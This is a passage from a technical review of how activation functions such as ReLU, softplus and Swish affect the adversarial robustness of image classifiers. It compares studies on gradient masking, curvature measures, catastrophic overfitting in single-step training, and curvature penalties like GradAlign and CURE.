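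Small differences in measured robustness are less reliable than large ones. Pang and colleagues found that switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack reversed the order of ReLU and softplus on WRN-34-10. Singla and colleagues used only PGD-20, so AutoAttack might have ranked their early-stopped networks differently, but the differences they found in the robust generalisation gap are too large for this to matter much. The CIFAR-10 ranking by Dang and colleagues is less certain because it relies on a one-step attack with added noise and isn't backed by similarly large differences.

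Dai and colleagues considered masking when they tested normally trained networks. The activation functions that did well against PGD also did well against Square Attack, and the researchers took this as a sign that obfuscated gradients were not responsible. The agreement does make misleading gradients less likely, but Square Attack was allowed so few queries that it partly measured how long it took to find a harmful perturbation rather than whether one existed. They tested their adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, which is a much better test.

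Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from AutoAttack at a single budget. Masking could in theory explain part of the rise in robust accuracy as curvature increased from 1 to 7, since sharper bends make gradients less reliable over a finite step. If it did, accuracy should have kept rising or levelled off at higher curvatures. Instead it fell, and ReLU, which has the sharpest bend, also scored below the tuned functions.

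### Why smooth functions can help the attacker

An attack on a smooth network should, if anything, be more accurate than the same attack on a ReLU network. Xie and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by attacking the same trained ReLU networks twice with PGD-1, first with ReLU's own slope in the backward pass and then with the slope of a softplus.

| ReLU network | Accuracy, attack with ReLU's slope | Accuracy, attack with softplus's slope |
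|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial training | 48.7% | 48.0% |

ReLU's corner evidently causes slight gradient masking against a one-step attack, so a weak attack overstates ReLU's robustness relative to that of a smooth function. After adversarial training, however, the bias is small, at 0.7 points in this test.

Smooth activation functions still need strong testing. They can saturate, as tanh does and as the unit in the example at the start of this section did. Training can also enlarge the weights until a gently curved activation function produces sharp bends in the network's output, as in the two-layer SiLU example.

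Masking can also come from the training method. Networks trained with a one-step attack, like those of Xie and colleagues, can become resistant to that attack but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing framework, cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES masked gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty strengths. Changing the activation function could change how much masking a given training recipe produces, so each new combination of function and recipe needs its own test.

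### What AutoAttack leaves untested

Most recent activation studies rely on AutoAttack alone. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate the result because the ensemble contains varied attacks, including one that needs no gradients. This is reasonable for standard activation functions, but inflation is still possible because the gradient-free attack, Square Attack, can run out of queries on an image for which a harmful perturbation exists.

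AutoAttack also cannot replace an adaptive attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces AutoAttack's popularity to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which called for diverse attacks, evidence that they had converged, and attacks adapted to the defence. AutoAttack uses diverse attacks and checks their progress, but its settings are fixed, so it cannot adapt to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For an activation function with an unusual shape, such as LiSHT or a learned spline, someone would have to study how its gradients fail and design an attack around those failures.

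Another limitation is the use of a single perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that robustness is a curve of accuracy against the permitted perturbation, and that two networks can lose accuracy at different rates as the perturbation grows. The paper replaces the fixed budget with a collection of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack on most defences at every budget tested. An activation function that ranks first at 8/255 might rank lower at 4/255, and the sweep by Yu and colleagues cannot show whether the best curvature depends on the budget. Testing at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, as the 2025 study of salient information did, would show this and add little compute compared with training.

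Some criticisms of AutoAttack matter less here. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) avoided it as the main test because it reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Adversarially trained networks keep enough accuracy for a comparison. The paper also cites a complaint that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect, but the networks in these studies are not designed to detect attacks. More relevant here, two of the design changes in *Beyond Accuracy* improved robustness under a mixture of one-step and PGD attacks but not under AutoAttack. The differences were not statistically significant, but an activation study that used only the weaker attacks could have reported them as gains.

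## Whether the curvature results conflict, and what maximum curvature measures

Singla and colleagues recommended low curvature in 2021, and Yu and colleagues recommended a maximum curvature between 4 and 10 in 2026. Their data mostly agree, even though the recommendations look incompatible. Both teams trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Swish functions of varying α. The maximum curvature of Swish is α/2, so the two sets of results can be compared on the same scale.

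| Maximum curvature | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.8 | 73.57% |
| 0.5 (SiLU) | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 80.55% |
| 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.1 | 83.39% |
| 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.1 | 84.48% |
| 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.6 | 83.57% |
| Infinite (ReLU) | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.2 | 83.73% |

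These results are from the end of training. From the first row to the fifth, robust accuracy rises by 42 points on the training images and by 5 on the test images, so the gap grows by 37 points even though the network becomes more robust on new images. Low curvature can reduce overfitting while moderate curvature gives the best test accuracy, because the first claim is about the gap and the second is about accuracy on the test images.

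The 2021 table already shows a hint of the later peak. ReLU, the limit of Swish as α grows, has a robust test accuracy 1.4 points below that of the network with a curvature of 5. Singla and colleagues noted that accuracy starts to fall as Swish approaches ReLU, but they did not present the best intermediate point as a separate finding.

The two studies disagree more about the size of the effect. Raising the curvature from 0.5 to 5 added 1.7 points in the 2021 study, or 2.0 with early stopping. Raising it from 0.5 to 7 added 6.7 points in the 2026 study. The studies used different tests (PGD-20 and AutoAttack) and different training methods.

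### Where low curvature did win on test images

On CIFAR-100, the 2021 results do conflict with those of Yu and colleagues. In the 2021 results, robust test accuracy at the end of training fell as curvature rose from SiLU to GELU to ReLU, but Yu and colleagues found a peak at curvatures between 4 and 10 on this dataset too.

Early stopping removes most of the conflict. At their best checkpoints, the same three networks were within about half a point of one another. Low curvature helped only where overfitting was severe and nothing else limited the overfitting.

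DAJAT, the main training method in the 2026 experiments, limits overfitting through heavy image alterations and weight perturbation. When Stutz and colleagues tested similar measures separately on a ReLU network, each removed most of the robust generalisation gap. Weight perturbation, for example, cut it from 52.1 to 11.2 points. A low-curvature activation has little overfitting left to prevent in a network trained this way, but it still makes the training images harder to fit.

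This cannot be the full explanation, because Yu and colleagues found the same peak with TRADES. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, TRADES left a gap of 40.9 points, and robust test accuracy still fell by 3.3 points after its best checkpoint.

A large gap also does not imply a large decline during training. The Swish network with a curvature of 5 had a gap five times as large as SiLU's, but it ended only 0.8 points below its best checkpoint, compared with 0.5 points for SiLU. Within the Swish family, then, low curvature hardly reduced robust overfitting, strictly defined as a late fall in test robustness.

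### Whether extra data removes the benefit

If low curvature helps by limiting overfitting, extra training images should make it unnecessary. Stutz and colleagues found that additional unlabelled images cut the gap to 5.7 points and eliminated the late fall.

The WRN-28-10 results from Dai and colleagues fit this prediction. Without generated images, SiLU was slightly ahead of ReLU, but with six million of them it fell behind. With those images, robust accuracy also varied with curvature. It was lowest for softplus, higher for SiLU and highest for the sharper, learned versions of both, with ReLU slightly below the learned versions.

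But Gowal and colleagues saw no such reversal on the same architecture, so extra data does not always make low curvature a disadvantage. The effect of extra data may depend on how easily training can sharpen a gently curved activation function by enlarging the parameters around it.

### One curve at different scales

Softplus and Swish both obey the scaling identity

$$\sigma_\alpha(x)=\frac{\sigma_1(\alpha x)}{\alpha}$$

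where σ₁ is the member of the family with α = 1. Every other member is the same curve, shrunk by a factor of α in both directions. The following derivation builds on this identity and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose that a batch normalisation layer feeds the activation function. Let n be the normalised value, γ the gain, b the bias and w a weight in the next layer. Then

$$w\,\sigma_\alpha(\gamma n+b)=\frac{w}{\alpha}\,\sigma_1(\alpha\gamma n+\alpha b)$$

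Multiplying a SiLU unit's gain and bias by α and dividing the next weight by α has exactly the same effect as replacing SiLU with the sharper Swish function. For example, Swish with α = 14 has a maximum curvature of 7. If a unit using it has gain γ = 1, bias b = 0.1 and next weight w = 2, the matching SiLU unit has a gain of 14, a bias of 1.4 and a next weight of 1/7.

| n | Swish input | Swish output × 2 | SiLU input | SiLU output × 1/7 |
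|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5911 | 4.2 | 0.5911 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.0396 | −1.4 | −0.0396 |

The substitution works throughout ResNet-18, including its skip connections, as long as every gain and bias changes by the same factor. The two networks then give every image the same class scores and, in exact arithmetic, give every attack the same gradients. Their robust accuracies are identical, even though the activation function's maximum curvature is 7 in one network and 0.5 in the other.

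### What α changes during training

Since α does not limit what these networks can compute, its effect on robustness must come from training. It enters in three ways.

Training usually starts with gains of 1 and biases of 0. If the normalised values follow a standard normal distribution, 98% of them initially fall within SiLU's central bend, where its second derivative is positive. With α = 14, only 14% fall within the bend. The SiLU network starts out nearly linear, while the network with α = 14 starts out close to a ReLU network.

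The choice of α also affects how fast the shape can change. Let G = αγ be the gain of the matching SiLU network. By the chain rule, the gradient for G is 1/α times the gradient for γ, and a change in G has the same effect as a change 1/α as large in γ. One gradient step on G therefore changes the effective shape 1/α² times as much as a step on γ, or 1/196 as much for α = 14.

Weight decay penalises the square of each gain it applies to, so a gain of 14 incurs 196 times the penalty of a gain of 1. This is consistent with the finding in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that smooth activations need normalisation parameters to be exempt from weight decay. It may also explain why Dai's and Gowal's experiments disagree, if they treated these parameters differently.

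All three effects can be cancelled exactly under gradient descent with momentum. A SiLU network would follow the same training path as the Swish network with α = 14 if its gains started at 14 and had 196 times the learning rate and 1/196 of the weight decay. Its biases would need the same changes to learning rate and weight decay. Its final layer would need starting weights 1/14 as large, 1/196 of the learning rate and 196 times the weight decay. The convolutions need no change, because the normalisation layer after each one cancels the scale of its output.

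The recommended range of 4 to 10 therefore depends on more than the activation function. If gains started at 2 instead of 1, with four times the learning rate, a quarter of the weight decay, and matching changes to the biases and final layer, the same networks would do best between 2 and 5. ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 both use batch normalisation, which gives their activation inputs a similar scale at the start of training. A network without it could have a quite different best range, although Yu and colleagues call theirs "architecture-agnostic".

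ReLU has no such range to find. ReLU(αx)/α equals ReLU(x), so rescaling leaves the function unchanged.

The 2026 gains are still real. Starting points and step sizes matter a great deal in deep learning, and a single number in the activation function is a convenient way to set them. But the explanation for the gains changes, because a SiLU network is not too gently curved to be robust and may only be slow to become sharper.

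### Other properties that change with α

A higher α also makes Swish's dip below zero shallower, and at α = 14 the dip is only 0.02 deep. But the dip is unlikely to explain the trend in robustness, because robustness rose and fell the same way with softplus, which has no dip.

Softplus and Swish both suppress negative inputs more completely as α rises. At a maximum curvature of 7, both have almost zero slope at an input of −1. Yu and colleagues call this suppression rectification strength and describe α as a way to vary it while controlling curvature. But within each family, α sets both rectification strength and curvature, so either could have caused the rise in robustness up to a curvature of 4.

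A different family could separate them:

$$\sigma(x)=kx+(1-k)\,\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$$

The activation function's slope runs from k to 1, and its maximum curvature is (1 − k)α/4. With k = 0 and α = 28, the maximum curvature is 7 and the function blocks negative inputs almost entirely. With k = 0.5 and α = 56, the maximum curvature is still 7, but half of each negative input passes through. If maximum curvature governs robustness, the two functions should be about equally robust.

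They would probably not have the same generalisation gap, though, because raising k was enough to shrink the gap in the LeakyReLU sweep.

### Measures that do not depend on scale

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, faced a related problem when they measured the curvature of whole networks. Multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten, although the function is no less linear than before. Robust networks tend to have small gradients, which by itself makes their Hessians small. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divided one by the other:

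$$C_f(x)=\frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|+\varepsilon}$$

Here f is the loss, the numerator is the norm of the input Hessian (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Relative to the gradient, the loss can differ from its linear approximation by at most half the maximum of C times the length of the perturbation. In one of their comparisons, adversarial training lowered the Hessian norm twelvefold but normalised curvature only fourfold.

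Normalised curvature also gave steadier measurements. In an ordinary network, the Hessian norm was more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by about 2.5%. The paper leaves the reason for this stability to future work.

Dividing by the gradient does not rescue maximum curvature as a property of a single activation function. For softplus, the ratio is

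$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha''(x)}{\sigma_\alpha'(x)}=\alpha\,(1-s(\alpha x))$$

which can still be as large as α. The ratio ignores the scale of a function's output but not of its input. For a whole network this is harmless, because the scale of the pixels is fixed. Inside the network, the scale of the activation inputs is not. For SiLU, GELU and Mish the ratio fails in another way, since it becomes infinite at the bottom of the dip, where the slope is zero.

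Srinivas and colleagues accounted for this in their network. Besides penalising α in each softplus layer, they fixed how much each convolution can stretch its input and penalised the upper limit on how much each normalisation layer can magnify its input. Without those limits, training could offset a lower α with larger values in other layers.

The weight Hessian also depends on how the weights are scaled. Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of one adversarially trained network without affecting its robustness. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue, originally 1,990, fell to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down. Yu and colleagues explained their peak with a measure that averages the Hessian's squared diagonal entries over the number of parameters, and this measure does not correct for the scale of the weights. In the Swish and SiLU networks that compute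 the same function, the diagonal entries for the gains differ by a factor of 196.

Stutz and colleagues avoided the problem by perturbing each layer in proportion to the length of its weight vector and measuring how much the robust loss rose. They used both random perturbations and the worst ones they could find.

| Activation | Rise in loss, random | Rise in loss, worst found | Robust test accuracy |
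|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% |
| GELU | 1.55 | 4.12 | 38.9% |
| SiLU | 1.71 | 4.20 | 40.0% |
| Mish | 1.56 | 3.54 | 40.2% |

Of the four activation functions, ReLU had the flattest loss under random perturbations and the sharpest under worst-case ones. Across all the networks tested, sharpness under random perturbations correlated more strongly with robustness than worst-case sharpness did (0.85 versus 0.54). Worst-case sharpness is also a noisy measure, since retraining the ReLU network lowered it from about 6.5 to 5.1. On this evidence, the claim that ReLU is less robust because its loss is sharper depends on how one measures sharpness.

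### How far each function is from a straight line

Another scale-free measure is the share of the variance in an activation function's output that the best-fitting straight line leaves unexplained. Unlike maximum curvature, this share is finite for ReLU and LeakyReLU. The calculation below is rough and does not come from the papers. It assumes that activation inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

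For Swish, the share depends on α times the gain, and the gains after training are unknown. The table assumes a gain of one third in every layer, which gives Swish with α = 2 the same share as LeakyReLU with k = 0.2. Those two networks had almost identical accuracies. The gaps are from Singla and colleagues.

| Activation | Share a line cannot reproduce | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, α = 0.5 | 1% | 1.8 |
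| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | 4% | 4.0 |
| SiLU | 5% | 7.2 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.3 | 10% | 13.4 |
| Swish, α = 2 | 13% | 20.1 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | 14% | 20.3 |
| Swish, α = 4 | 24% | 33.1 |
| ReLU | 27% | 33.0 |
| Swish, α = 10 | 29% | 38.6 |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | 45% | 37.7 |

With one adjustable parameter, the smooth functions and the functions with corners fall close to a single curve. LiSHT also fits this curve. It had the largest gap, which maximum curvature could not explain. Because LiSHT is symmetric, the best straight line through it is flat and accounts for none of its variance.

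The agreement could still be a coincidence. In real networks, gains vary between layers and biases are not zero. The measure doesn't explain why robust test accuracy peaks where it does. Stutz and colleagues also found that the gap was no smaller for SiLU than for ReLU. To fit the measure, their SiLU network would need much larger gains, which would be surprising if their weight decay, which was ten times stronger, applied to the gains. Reading the gains from saved networks would test this without new training.

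### An experiment to separate the explanations

The scaling identity makes it possible to test changes in training without changing the family of functions. Starting from an ordinary SiLU network, one could raise the initial gains to 14, multiply the learning rate for the gains and biases by 196, or divide their weight decay by 196. Testing every combination takes eight networks, all with the final layer's settings adjusted to match α = 14. The network with all three changes should reproduce the result for Swish with α = 14, apart from rounding and random variation, so comparing the two would help check the code.

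If the higher initial gains alone recovered most of the 6.7 points, the benefit of moderate curvature would come from starting close to ReLU. If the lower weight decay recovered most of them, the 2026 comparison would mainly show that SiLU was over-regularised. Repeating the eight runs with several million extra images would show how much of any difference comes from overfitting, provided robust accuracy is recorded on both training and test images at the best and last checkpoints.

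## Whether activations act through the attack, the weight updates or the network's curvature

A smooth activation function could make an adversarially trained network more robust by strengthening the attack in the inner step. If so, its advantage over ReLU should shrink as training uses more attack steps, because extra steps also strengthen the attack on a ReLU network. It could instead improve the weight updates in the outer step, in which case the network should fit its adversarial examples better and have a lower loss on the training images. Or it could make the trained network's output bend less as the image changes, in which case penalizing curvature directly should help a ReLU network as much as switching to a smooth activation does.

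Single-step training is a good place to start, because the whole attack depends on one gradient and can fail completely.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that single-step training, which researchers had long dismissed as ineffective, could work if the attack started from a random point within the budget. They trained a ResNet-18 to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, and also described how the method fails. The table gives their results at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD.

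| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting is gradual and lowers robustness only on new images. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one case in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, because the network had learned to resist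 only the attack it trained on. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different attack, a one-step version of DeepFool.

### Why one gradient step fails when the loss bends

Consider an image with one pixel, which the attacker can change by up to 0.1 either way. Let the loss be

$$L(\delta)=0.5+0.4\sin(\omega\delta)$$

where a larger ω makes the loss bend more sharply. At the clean image the slope is 0.4ω, which is positive, so a one-step attack always moves to δ = 0.1.

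| ω | Loss at δ = 0.1 | Highest loss within the budget | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5π | 0.9 | 0.9 | δ = 0.1 |
| 10π | 0.5 | 0.9 | δ = 0.05 |
| 15π | 0.1 | 0.9 | δ = 0.033 and δ = −0.1 |

The single step finds the worst perturbation when ω = 5π, but when ω = 15π it finds a point where the loss is lower than on the clean image. Steps of 0.025 would do much better, reaching a loss of 0.87 on the first step.

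Single-step training reduces the loss only at the point the attack returns. In this example, it could cut that loss from 0.9 to 0.1 by increasing the loss's curvature, without making the worst perturbation less harmful. The result would look like the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded.

### Gradient alignment

To measure how much the gradient turns within the budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point:

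$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)\right]$$

Here η is drawn uniformly from within the budget. This gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient always points the same way and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In the one-pixel example, it is 1 for ω = 5π, 0 for 10π and −0.33 for 15π. In the ResNet-18 that collapsed, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

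The measure also helps explain why a random start works. Training turned out not to need the greater variety of perturbations that Wong and colleagues had credited for the random start's success. A one-step attack from the clean image changes every pixel by the full budget. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced ten-step PGD to do the same, the network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD.

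They argued that a random start instead helps by shortening the perturbation, which gives the gradient less distance over which to change direction. With a random start and the recommended step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. A 7/255 step from the clean image worked almost as well (45.4% versus 45.6%, both with early stopping).

A random start does not remove the underlying problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start failed completely at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

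They proposed GradAlign, which adds λ(1 − alignment) to the training loss. These are the robust accuracies of their ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, without early stopping:

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| One step, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| One step, GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two steps, GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
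| Ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The two-step average at 16/255 has a standard deviation of 14 points because only some runs collapsed. GradAlign helped where it prevented a collapse and otherwise made little difference, though under AutoAttack at 8/255 it still beat the random start, 44.5% to 42.8%.

GradAlign makes single-step training about three times slower, which removes much of the appeal of training with a single step. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the class scores instead of the gradients took half the training time and worked better. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the random noise on the images. Researchers still use GradAlign. *SORA* (2026), a paper on second-order attacks in fast adversarial training, applies it with λ = 0.2 for every architecture and dataset.

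### Smooth activation functions in single-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, and traced its collapse to one filter. The filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise. Its ReLU units were mostly off on clean images, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Removing the filter raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

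A smooth activation function might help because its slope changes much less than ReLU's when noise moves an input across zero. If the activation inputs of a single softplus filter all stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, the filter's gradient alignment would remain above 0.99. Training could still lower the alignment by enlarging the filter's weights, and the weights of the harmful filter in the ReLU network did grow substantially.

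In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with a one-step attack at 8/255 and no random start. The ReLU network collapsed, but the smooth functions softplus, SiLU, ELU and GELU all prevented the collapse or greatly reduced it. With softplus, training became steadier as α decreased, and α = 2, with a maximum curvature of 0.5, gave the best results.

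Li and colleagues attributed this to smoothness, noting that ELU, which they described as the smoother function, trained more steadily than GELU. But ELU has the higher maximum curvature (1 versus 0.80), and its second derivative jumps at zero. Maximum curvature could explain the softplus results, but not the difference between ELU and GELU.

Softplus had benefits beyond preventing the collapse. Li and colleagues also tried two other remedies. One blanked out some pixels before computing the attack, and the other moved the first convolution across the image two pixels at a time instead of one. The table shows robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with and without softplus.

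| Other remedy | ReLU | Softplus, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Blanked-out pixels | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Larger stride in the first layer | 47.2% | 49.8% |

Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points for the network with blanked-out pixels and by 2.0 points for the one with a larger stride. Neither ReLU network had collapsed, so something other than preventing collapse must explain these gains.

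With softplus alone, clean accuracy was only 74.9%, compared with 82.6% for a ReLU network trained with ten-step PGD. Adding the larger stride raised it to 82.1%. That combination reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.8 points below the ten-step network.

Results were similar on WRN-34-10, a much larger network. ReLU with a random start collapsed, while softplus without one reached 44.1% under AutoAttack. With the larger stride, using softplus raised robustness from 46.0% to 47.3%.

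### Whether the advantage shrinks with more attack steps

The attack explanation accounts well for why softplus prevents collapse, since a ten-step attack prevents it even with ReLU. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) provides further evidence that a poor attack causes the collapse. Switching to PGD for a few batches whenever training collapsed let the network recover and finish training with useful robustness.

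It is less clear what happens to the remaining two points when training uses more steps. Li and colleagues took their training settings from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, where softplus beat ReLU on ResNet-18 by 0.7 or 1.5 points with multi-step training, depending on the training method and test. The advantage may therefore shrink a little with more steps, but the two studies used different values of α (2 and 10) and chose their final checkpoints differently.

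Larger networks give mixed results too. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10 with softplus and with ReLU, then tested both versions with an attack aimed at every wrong class. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.9 points with ordinary adversarial training but lost by 0.3 with TRADES.

On ImageNet, catastrophic overfitting does not explain the gains from smooth functions, because the ReLU network that Xie and colleagues trained remained robust to PGD-200. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found no collapse in a ResNet-50 at the same budget of 4/255, where robust accuracy was 30.5% with GradAlign and 30.6% without it. If a rapidly turning gradient had been limiting ReLU's robustness, GradAlign's penalty should have helped. However, they gave the penalty a weight λ of only 0.01, a twentieth of the value for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

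In the backward-pass experiment by Xie and colleagues, smoothing the inner step (the attack) helped less than smoothing the outer step (the weight updates), which also suggests that the attack accounts for less than half of the ImageNet gain.

The main experiment missing from these studies is training both ReLU and a smooth function with the same recipe at several numbers of attack steps. It could compare ReLU and softplus at one, two, four and ten steps, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on ImageNet at 4/255, with several runs of each network. On CIFAR-10, the one-step ReLU network would need early stopping or another remedy for its collapse, which would otherwise hide any smaller effect.

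Even then, a shrinking advantage would have two possible explanations, because training with more attack steps also makes the network less curved. Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line approximation within the budget. The departure was around 10 in WRN-28-10 networks trained with one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. To isolate the attack's effect, the experiment could also include ReLU networks that use softplus's slope only when computing the attack. If the attack is responsible, these networks should match softplus networks at one step and lose their advantage over plain ReLU at ten.

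### Whether the training loss falls

The loss recorded during adversarial training is a poor measure of how well the weight updates work, because it also depends on the attack. If a smooth activation function both strengthens the attack and helps the network learn, the first effect raises the loss and the second lowers it, so the loss might not change. A fair comparison would measure every network's loss on the training images under the same strong attack.

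Two studies measured robust accuracy on the training images in this way. Singla and colleagues found that SiLU networks fit the adversarial examples less well than ReLU networks, while Stutz and colleagues found the opposite, so the prediction held in only one of the two training recipes.

The best evidence that smoothing improves the weight updates is still the backward-pass experiment, where smoothing only the outer step raised robust accuracy. Testing its networks on their training images with the same strong attack would show whether they gained accuracy by fitting those images better. If robust accuracy rose on test images but not on training images, the smooth slope would be acting as a regulariser.

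### Penalising curvature directly

If low curvature makes networks robust, it should do so whatever the activation function, and perhaps even without adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a method called CURE. They took normally trained networks and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs on clean images, with a penalty on the change in gradient over a short distance h:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|^2$$

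Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, a direction in which the loss tends to bend sharply. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust accuracies under PGD-20 were:

| Training | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The penalty gave most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Gradient masking does not appear to explain this. On WRN-28-10, accuracy was still 41.1% under a 100-step attack, and a gradient-free attack was less effective, leaving it at 44.5%.

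Later comparisons were less favourable to CURE. Qin and colleagues tested a published CURE network with their strongest attack and measured 37.6% accuracy. Their own version, a WRN-28-8 with softplus and a different learning-rate schedule, reached 45.4%, which was 3.4 points below adversarial training with the same architecture and activation function. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that the original ResNet-18 result was well below the 45.1% from single-step training with a random start, even though the ResNet-18 result came from a weaker test.

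Qin and colleagues proposed another penalty, local linearity regularisation. It first searches for the permitted perturbation at which the loss departs most from its straight-line approximation:

$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

In the one-pixel example, γ rises from 0.23 for ω = 5π to 1.26 for 10π. Training then minimises

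$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(x)+\mu\,|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)|$$

at that perturbation. The two added terms limit the bend and the slope. For any permitted perturbation, the change in loss is at most the change predicted by the slope plus γ, so making both small limits the harm an attack can do.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using WRN-28-8 networks, all with softplus:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
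|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Local linearity | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Under the strongest attack, the local linearity penalty beat adversarial training by 2.3 points. On ImageNet, it reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, a record in 2019, and trained five times faster than adversarial training. But the method needs a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues did not use it with ReLU. The comparison therefore can't show whether the penalty would make a smooth activation function unnecessary.

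In a later comparison, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cited 44.5% robust accuracy for a two-step version of the method on WRN-28-8. Their GradAlign network reached 47.6% on the smaller ResNet-18, although the two tests used different attacks.

### Bend and slope

Both successful penalties can reduce the size of the loss gradients as well as the curvature, because they shrink when the loss is scaled down, as the Hessian norm does. Smaller gradients also limit how much a perturbation can raise the loss.

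GradAlign depends only on the gradient's direction, so it comes closer to testing the effect of a linear loss separately from its slope. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it did not significantly improve robustness when used without adversarial examples, so reducing curvature without limiting the slope is evidently not enough to make a network robust. A perfectly linear loss has a gradient alignment of 1 even if it is steep, and a small perturbation can then still increase the loss a lot.

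Srinivas and colleagues applied a penalty to the activation functions themselves. They used a centred softplus, which is always zero at zero:

$$\sigma_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}\right)$$

As β falls towards zero, centred softplus approaches the straight line x/2, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit. With β = 0.1, applying ordinary softplus ten times in a row turns an input of 0 into 24. Centring removes this shift without changing the curvature.

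Each activation layer learns its own β. Alongside their limits on how much the other layers can stretch their inputs, including a learned limit γⱼ for each batch normalisation layer, they added this penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda_\beta\sum_i\beta_i+\lambda_\gamma\sum_j\log\gamma_j$$

They report that these networks had lower curvature and were more robust than ordinary networks, with similar clean accuracy, and that training them took a fraction of the computation adversarial training needs. The penalty limits how much each layer stretches its input, which also limits the network's gradients, so the gain cannot be attributed to gentler activation functions alone.

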